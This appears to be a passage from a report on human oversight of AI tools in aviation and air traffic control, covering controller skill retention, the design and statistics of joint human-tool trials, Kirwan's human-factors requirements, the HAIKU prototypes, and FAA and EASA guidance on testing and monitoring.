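### Keeping users able to take over

Procter and Rouncefield suggest that controllers should rotate between roles and continue to control by hand. They cite a UK requirement that controllers spend at least 14 hours a month controlling to keep their validation, the approval to work a particular sector. The study of long-haul pilots supports regular practice, but not any particular number of hours. A quota would protect skill only if regulators counted hands-on controlling and excluded time spent watching an agent.

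If 30 controllers each need 14 hours of manual practice a month, their unit has to run one sector without the agent for 14 hours a day. If the sector can take extra flights only because of the agent, managers must send some of them elsewhere during those hours. Managers may prefer to schedule the practice for quiet periods, when it does little to prepare controllers for a failure in heavy traffic.

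Rotating roles within a shift would spread out the practice and could keep each spell of supervision to about half an hour, which Bainbridge cites as the limit for effective watching. But six hours of work would then include 11 changes of role. If each handover took three minutes, they would take 33 minutes in total, and people could forget to pass something on at any of them. The case for rotation still rests on research on attention and practice, and it needs a trial with people supervising AI agents.

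Some direct evidence supports training people with failures. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Dietrich Manzey and colleagues had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the aid's rare failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, although the training did not remove the risk of following wrong advice. For controllers and pilots, such training uses simulator time and takes people off the roster. Bainbridge adds that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Mohrmann likewise wants pilots to practise working out what is happening when no checklist fits. Bainbridge thinks staging extra failures in live operations would be a mistake, because users would stop trusting the system.

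Adaptive allocation returns a task to the user from time to time. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in 1996 with people who monitored automated engine gauges while doing other simulated flying tasks. The participants detected few of the automation's failures at first. After doing the engine task by hand for ten minutes, they detected significantly more when the automation resumed. This is encouraging for such a brief measure, but the participants got the task back under controlled conditions. An agent that handed conflicts back to a controller just as a storm arrived would add to the workload when it was already high, so designers would need to let the controller postpone the change.

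Even with these measures, a controller can make only one radio call at a time. Staffing for degraded operation means planning for the traffic that people can handle after the agent stops. In the takeover example, a limit of 12 aircraft leaves nearly two minutes to spare but cuts the capacity of a 16-aircraft sector by a quarter. Managers could instead keep a spare controller on call to help with planning and calls to neighbouring sectors. One spare for every four sectors would be fairly cheap and would work well when a single agent failed. But if all four sectors run the same software, one fault could stop every agent at once, leaving three of the four controllers without help.

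## Testing the person and the tool together

A safe staffing limit depends on how long controllers take to notice that an agent has stopped and to regain control of the traffic. Tests of the software alone can't measure those times or show whether people make better decisions with a tool than without it.

Suppose a conflict-resolution tool gives a good solution in 950 of 1,000 conflicts, while controllers working alone handle 970 well. When controllers use the tool with one display, they catch 30 of its 50 bad solutions and spoil five of the good ones. That leaves 25 poor outcomes, fewer than the 30 they would have had alone. With a more cluttered display, they catch only 15 of the bad solutions and still spoil five good ones, which leaves 40 poor outcomes even though the tool is still 95% accurate.

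Testing the controller and the tool separately doesn't show how reliable they are together. Multiplying their error rates, 3% and 5%, gives 1.5 poor outcomes in 1,000, but this assumes that the controller judges each solution independently. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (2025) warns that when users anchor on an AI's recommendation, its biases can add to their own and make the joint system less reliable.

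### What to measure

| Measure | How researchers can obtain it | Mistake it helps to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Combined errors | Poor outcomes per 100 conflicts, with and without the tool | Taking the tool's accuracy for the joint result |
| Detection of tool failures | Share of planted faults that users notice, and how soon | Assuming that a supervisor will notice |
| Recovery time | Time from the fault until the traffic is under control again | Counting a very late discovery as a success |
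| Workload | Users' ratings and delays in answering the radio, before and after a fault | Hiding a short overload in an average |
| Reliance | Share of good advice followed, and share of bad advice followed | Reading a high acceptance rate as good judgement |

Researchers need to consider the two reliance figures together. A controller who follows 95% of the tool's good advice and 95% of its bad advice is not telling them apart, while one who follows 90% of the good advice and 20% of the bad mostly is. Researchers also need a comparison group without the tool, because some users who follow good advice would have chosen the same solution anyway.

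For a crew using a diversion assistant, a poor outcome might be landing with too little fuel or heading for an airport that closes before they arrive. Recovery time would run from a bad recommendation until the crew has a workable plan.

Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, notes that there is no simple metric for how easily a crew will make sense of a confusing emergency. Kirwan recommends realistic simulations that test what the crew knows about the situation and record how the aircraft performs, followed by interviews.

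### An example trial

In a hypothetical trial, a tool recommends solutions to en-route conflicts, which the controller gives to pilots by radio. The researchers randomly assign 25 of 50 licensed controllers to work with the tool and the other 25 to work without it. Both groups handle the same traffic, because a conflict that the tool fails to solve may also be hard for a person.

Each controller gets the training the provider plans to give before live use, then handles 42 conflicts over two days. The tool gives good advice in 40 of them. In one of the remaining conflicts, its solution separates the two aircraft but creates a new conflict eight minutes later. In the other, its solution doesn't account for a storm detour that the controller has just approved. Both errors resemble failures listed in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Neither occurs on the first morning, so that controllers can get used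 to a tool that works. After that, the timing of the errors varies between controllers.

In the last half-hour, the tool stops receiving route changes and its list of conflicts freezes. The researchers leave this failure until the end because it can surprise each controller only once. They compare how soon each group notices a conflict missing from the frozen list.

Assessors judge the solutions from recordings, without knowing which group each controller was in. They require aircraft to stay separated even if no further instruction follows, a standard the Hawk agent failed to meet in its exam. The researchers set the pass marks in advance. For example, the aided group must produce no more poor solutions than the unaided group, and must notice the omitted conflict no more than 30 seconds later than the unaided group does.

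The results might look like this.

| Poor solutions | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| When the tool's advice was good | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| When the tool's advice was bad | 18 of 50 (36%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| All conflicts | 28 of 1,050 (2.7%) | 35 of 1,050 (3.3%) |

The aided group did slightly better overall, but the totals depend on how many errors the researchers planted. If the tool gave bad advice in one conflict in 100, the same rates would produce 1.4% poor solutions with the tool and 3.1% without it. At one in ten, the figures would be 4.5% and 3.7%, and at one in 14 the groups would do equally well. The developer therefore has to estimate separately how often the tool really gives bad advice, by running it on a large amount of recorded traffic.

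Even then, 36% may be too optimistic for a very reliable tool, because people tend to check less when errors are rare. The count also gives all poor solutions equal weight. If the tool's errors leave aircraft two miles apart and the controllers' own errors leave them four and a half, the assessors should report the distances too.

A cockpit version of the trial should use crews of two, since a first officer may catch what a captain misses. The planted error could be a fuel figure that leaves out the approach, or a recommended airport that other diverted flights are about to fill. Diversions take much longer than conflicts. If a crew could fly four in a day, 25 crews would produce only 100 decisions.

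### Rare errors and small samples

In the example, 18 of 50 bad recommendations led to poor solutions. Treating the 50 cases as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 50%. The true uncertainty is greater because each controller contributed two cases.

A trial with no failures at all also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If each trial has a probability p of failure, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that brings this chance down to 5%:

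(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

If all 25 aided controllers caught the conflict missing from the frozen list, as many as 12% of controllers in general might still miss it, because the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that serious joint errors occur in fewer than one conflict in 1,000, researchers would need 3,000 conflicts without such an error, or 250 hours of simulation at 12 conflicts an hour. Showing a rate below one in a million would take 250,000 hours. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

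Comparing two groups takes even more data. Suppose controllers make a serious error in one conflict in 1,000 without the tool, and the tool halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need about 47,000 conflicts, or nearly 4,000 hours of simulation, in each group.

The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real traffic. Testing a hundred controllers on the same ten conflicts teaches researchers a lot about those ten conflicts. If the tool fails only when a climbing aircraft meets a strong change of wind, and none of the ten includes this situation, testing more controllers won't reveal the fault.

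Researchers can get further by measuring separately how often the tool errs and how often users fail to catch its errors. If runs on recorded traffic show that a tool gives bad advice once in 10,000 conflicts, and users fail to catch 36% of the errors planted in a test, the joint system makes about one such error in 28,000 conflicts. This estimate holds only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. Researchers can't plant errors that nobody has thought of, and HFES warns that an AI's developers and users generally don't know its biases.

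Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that very high confidence in a system requires a thorough understanding of its internal design and operation as well as testing. Developers can seldom understand a learned model this well, so they may have to place simpler software around it, such as a rule-based check that blocks any recommendation leading to a predicted conflict. Engineers can analyse the check in full, but it needs its own data feed.

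### 165 questions for designers

A trial late in development can reveal a bad display, but by then the display is expensive to change. Barry Kirwan, who works at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, drew on seven decades of human-factors research to write requirements that designers can use from the first concept onwards. Each requirement is a question that the design team answers with yes, no, not applicable or to be decided, and the team must justify its answer. Kirwan counts 165 requirements in eight areas, 51 of them shared with EASA's guidance.

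| Area | Requirements | A matter it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Whether users help to identify hazards |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | Whether users have enough information to take over if the AI unexpectedly hands back control |
| Sense-making | 44 | Whether users can see the trade-offs the AI has made |
| Communication | 21 | Whether users know the limits of the AI's language abilities |
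| Teamworking | 11 | Whether enough skilled people are present to recover from a failure |
| Errors and failures | 13 | Whether users can check the true situation on displays that don't depend on the AI |
| Competencies and training | 18 | What new skills users need |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | How the tool will affect staffing |

The numbers for the areas add up to 167, two more than the stated total.

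Between December 2023 and January 2025, Kirwan applied the requirements to three prototypes from HAIKU, an EU-funded research project, usually spending a full day with each design team. One prototype, FOCUS, is for a pilot flying alone who is startled by a sudden event such as a lightning strike. Sensors record the pilot's breathing, heart rate and skin conductance, and a trained model checks these readings for signs of startle. An eye tracker shows where the pilot is looking. If the emergency requires the pilot to look at a different instrument, FOCUS highlights it. The pilot can switch the help off at any time.

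The review of FOCUS raised 27 issues for the designers to consider or test. Five pilots took part in the first simulation and 12 in the second. Pilots in the first had found the red highlighting too strong and had suggested a voice to back up the visual cues. The team added spoken directions such as "vertical speed!" and worked on showing clearly whether the AI was on or off. It also considered whether the highlights might interfere with other alerts, and how pilots could stay aware of the wider situation while following them.

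The AI tool COMBI helps a two-pilot crew whose destination and planned alternate have both become unavailable. It finds up to three suitable airports in less than a minute, a job that can take a crew 12 to 15 minutes, and lets the pilots change its priorities and ask for its reasons. Twelve pilots tried it in a simulator, and the trial led its designers to refine the division of roles and how pilots could follow the AI's reasoning.

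The tower prototype, ISA, proposes the order of landings and take-offs on a single runway. It predicts landing times using records of tens of thousands of landings, and displays each flight's place in the sequence with a one-line reason for any change. If the controller doesn't respond within a short time, ISA makes the change itself. A log could therefore show agreement when the controller was busy looking out of the window, so a test of ISA should record a lack of response separately from acceptance. The review of ISA focused on how the controller and the AI interact and what happens when either makes a mistake. Controllers said they would probably use ISA mainly in heavy traffic, partly to keep up their own skills.

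The design teams found the reviews useful, and the list of changes to FOCUS supports that view. But the review answers cannot replace measurements. The teams reported that pilots and controllers did not trust the prototypes too much, which they attributed to the users knowing they were prototypes. This tells a developer little about whether users would trust a finished product too much after a year of good service. Users also noticed errors in all three simulations, mostly caused by faulty databases, but the number they missed is unknown because no errors were planted. FOCUS received a "yes" on whether workload left the user able to plan ahead, even though its pilot was only reacting, because the episode was short.

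*A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teams in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps. Designers first analyse the users' tasks and then apply the requirements. After that, designers and users search systematically for hazards, run simulations, test training and readiness for operation, and monitor the tool in service.

### Guidance for the FAA's own systems

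*Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) is FAA-sponsored guidance for the AI tools that the agency buys and operates itself. It concentrates on decision-support tools, which may generate alerts, help diagnose faults or recommend plans. It covers air traffic control, traffic management and maintenance, and is meant for human-factors specialists, developers and the managers who buy systems.

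The FAA project *Human Factors Guidance for the Design, Implementation and Evaluation of AI/ML* began in December 2022 with funding of $913,453, according to its project description. A team led from Ohio State University was to identify likely uses of AI in air traffic control, then write practical advice on designing, introducing and evaluating the tools. The advice was to cover who does what, which functions a tool should have and how its interface should present them. This plan treats the user's role as part of design and evaluation, instead of leaving it to training once the software is finished.

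SMART, which recommends traffic plans to FAA specialists, falls closely within the scope of the guidance. The FAA could answer some of the lawmakers' questions about SMART by publishing how it applied the guidance and what the tests found. The guidance covers the FAA's own systems, so it does not set out how a manufacturer should test a cockpit assistant with pilots.

### What European approval would require

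In Europe, human factors rules are clearer for cockpit tools than for control-room tools. EASA's certification specification CS 25.1302 covers the controls and displays that crews of large aeroplanes use. It requires the equipment to suit its users in normal operation, during faults and in emergencies, and comes with detailed guidance on matters such as workload and alarms. Kirwan points out that air traffic management has no Europe-wide regulatory equivalent.

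When an air traffic provider assesses the safety of a new tool, it can use the SESAR programme's Human Performance Assessment Process to gather evidence about the people involved and build an argument about roles, the interface, teamwork and the move into operation. But the process is only guidance, so a provider can choose a less demanding approach, and two providers could present very different evidence for the same conflict tool.

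EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers both domains, and EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. Its objectives include providing evidence about the learning process and training data, assessing safety, and doing human-factors work on explanations, teaming and the handling of errors and failures.

The paper also sets initial limits on how critical machine-learning components can be. Aviation engineers assign each piece of software an assurance level based on how serious the effects of its failure could be. On aircraft, level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic, and level B where it could be hazardous, the next most serious category. EASA expected to restrict applications with machine-learning components at level A or B, or at the two most demanding levels for air traffic software, until it had more experience.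 It also said that developers should not reduce the level of a component inside an AI system, although they can sometimes do so for conventional equipment that has an independent backup.

These limits make it more important to test the joint system. In the example trial, more than a third of the bad recommendations led to poor solutions. That result would seriously weaken any argument by a developer that a conflict tool is less critical because the controller will catch its mistakes.

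EASA is basing its proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on the concept paper. According to its terms of reference, it will also develop acceptable means of compliance, which give developers a recognised way to meet a requirement. EASA's November 2025 slides move over-reliance from the ethics objectives to the human factors objectives, which makes sense because researchers can measure over-reliance with planted errors.

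AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the proposal would allow controlled experiments with AI in lower-risk areas, and that a second proposal, on the separate branches of aviation, would follow in 2026. Ryan reported that the second proposal had not yet been issued as of 10 September.

EASA's paper for the September conference of aviation authorities currently gives the most practical list of evidence. EASA suggests asking whether a developer's tests cover normal, abnormal and unusual conditions, and whether the human role in them is realistic. It says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It also suggests that AI tools used inside approved organisations may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. A user who starts from the tool's answer and glances at the traffic would not be verifying the output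 fully and independently.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, a tool's developer runs it on live data before anyone relies on it and records what it would have recommended. The users don't see the output and work as usual. This exposes the tool to storms, late data and odd requests that a simulator may leave out.

A sector with 12 conflicts an hour for 16 hours a day would produce 17,280 cases in 90 days. If assessors found no serious error among them, and the cases were independent, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors would be about one in 5,800. An airline testing a diversion assistant would have far fewer cases, under 300 a year if it ran 400 flights a day and one in 500 diverted. It could collect more by having the assistant prepare a plan on every flight and asking pilots to judge a random sample afterwards.

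When the tool disagrees with the controller during shadow operation, the recorded traffic can't show what would have happened if the tool's advice had been followed. For example, the tool might have turned an aircraft that the controller left alone. Developers can simulate the traffic from that moment, as Project Bluebird plans to do with digital copies of real flights. The recordings also give no evidence about how controllers would rely on the tool, because nobody has seen its advice.

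A provider could next show the advice to a controller who is not responsible for the traffic and record which recommendations that person would follow. Live use could then begin in quiet traffic, with the number of aircraft kept low enough for the controller to manage if the tool stopped.

### Monitoring after introduction

Kirwan considers monitoring in the first six to 12 months critical. EASA likewise wants regulators to ask how a developer will detect falling performance, misuse and data drift. Data drift occurs when the tool's inputs start to differ from the data it was trained on. New aircraft types or redesigned routes could cause this even if nobody changes the software.

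Suppose a tool predicts aircraft positions, and each week engineers can check 500 predictions against the radar, all from cases where nobody issued a new clearance. If 2% are normally wrong, they should expect about ten errors a week. An alarm set at 20 errors would seldom sound by chance, but if the error rate doubled, it would sound in about half the weeks.

Suppose that 50 of the 500 predictions concern thunderstorms, and the error rate rises from 2% to 20% for those predictions only. The expected total rises from ten errors to 19, so the alarm may not go off for weeks. A separate count for storms would rise from one error to ten and show the problem at once. Engineers should also test each new version of a learned tool on a fixed set of old cases, including those that earlier versions got wrong.

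Users may notice a new weakness before it appears in the statistics. The controllers Procter and Rouncefield observed already shared what they knew about their tools with colleagues, and a provider could ask each watch to pass this knowledge on to the engineers. Kirwan also suggests adding AI-related categories to the US and European incident-reporting systems.

Changes in users' behaviour are harder to interpret. Over a year, controllers might go from accepting 85% of recommendations to 97%, and from spending seven seconds on each to three. The advice may have improved, or the controllers may have stopped checking it. Assessors can test whether the advice has improved by judging a sample of old and new recommendations without knowing their dates.

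Planted errors in regular simulator training can test whether controllers and pilots check a tool's output less over time. If 16 of 25 controllers caught a planted error before the tool went live and 10 of 25 caught a similar one a year later, they may well be checking less. But a difference of that size could still be due to chance, so control centres or airlines that use the same tool would need to pool their results.
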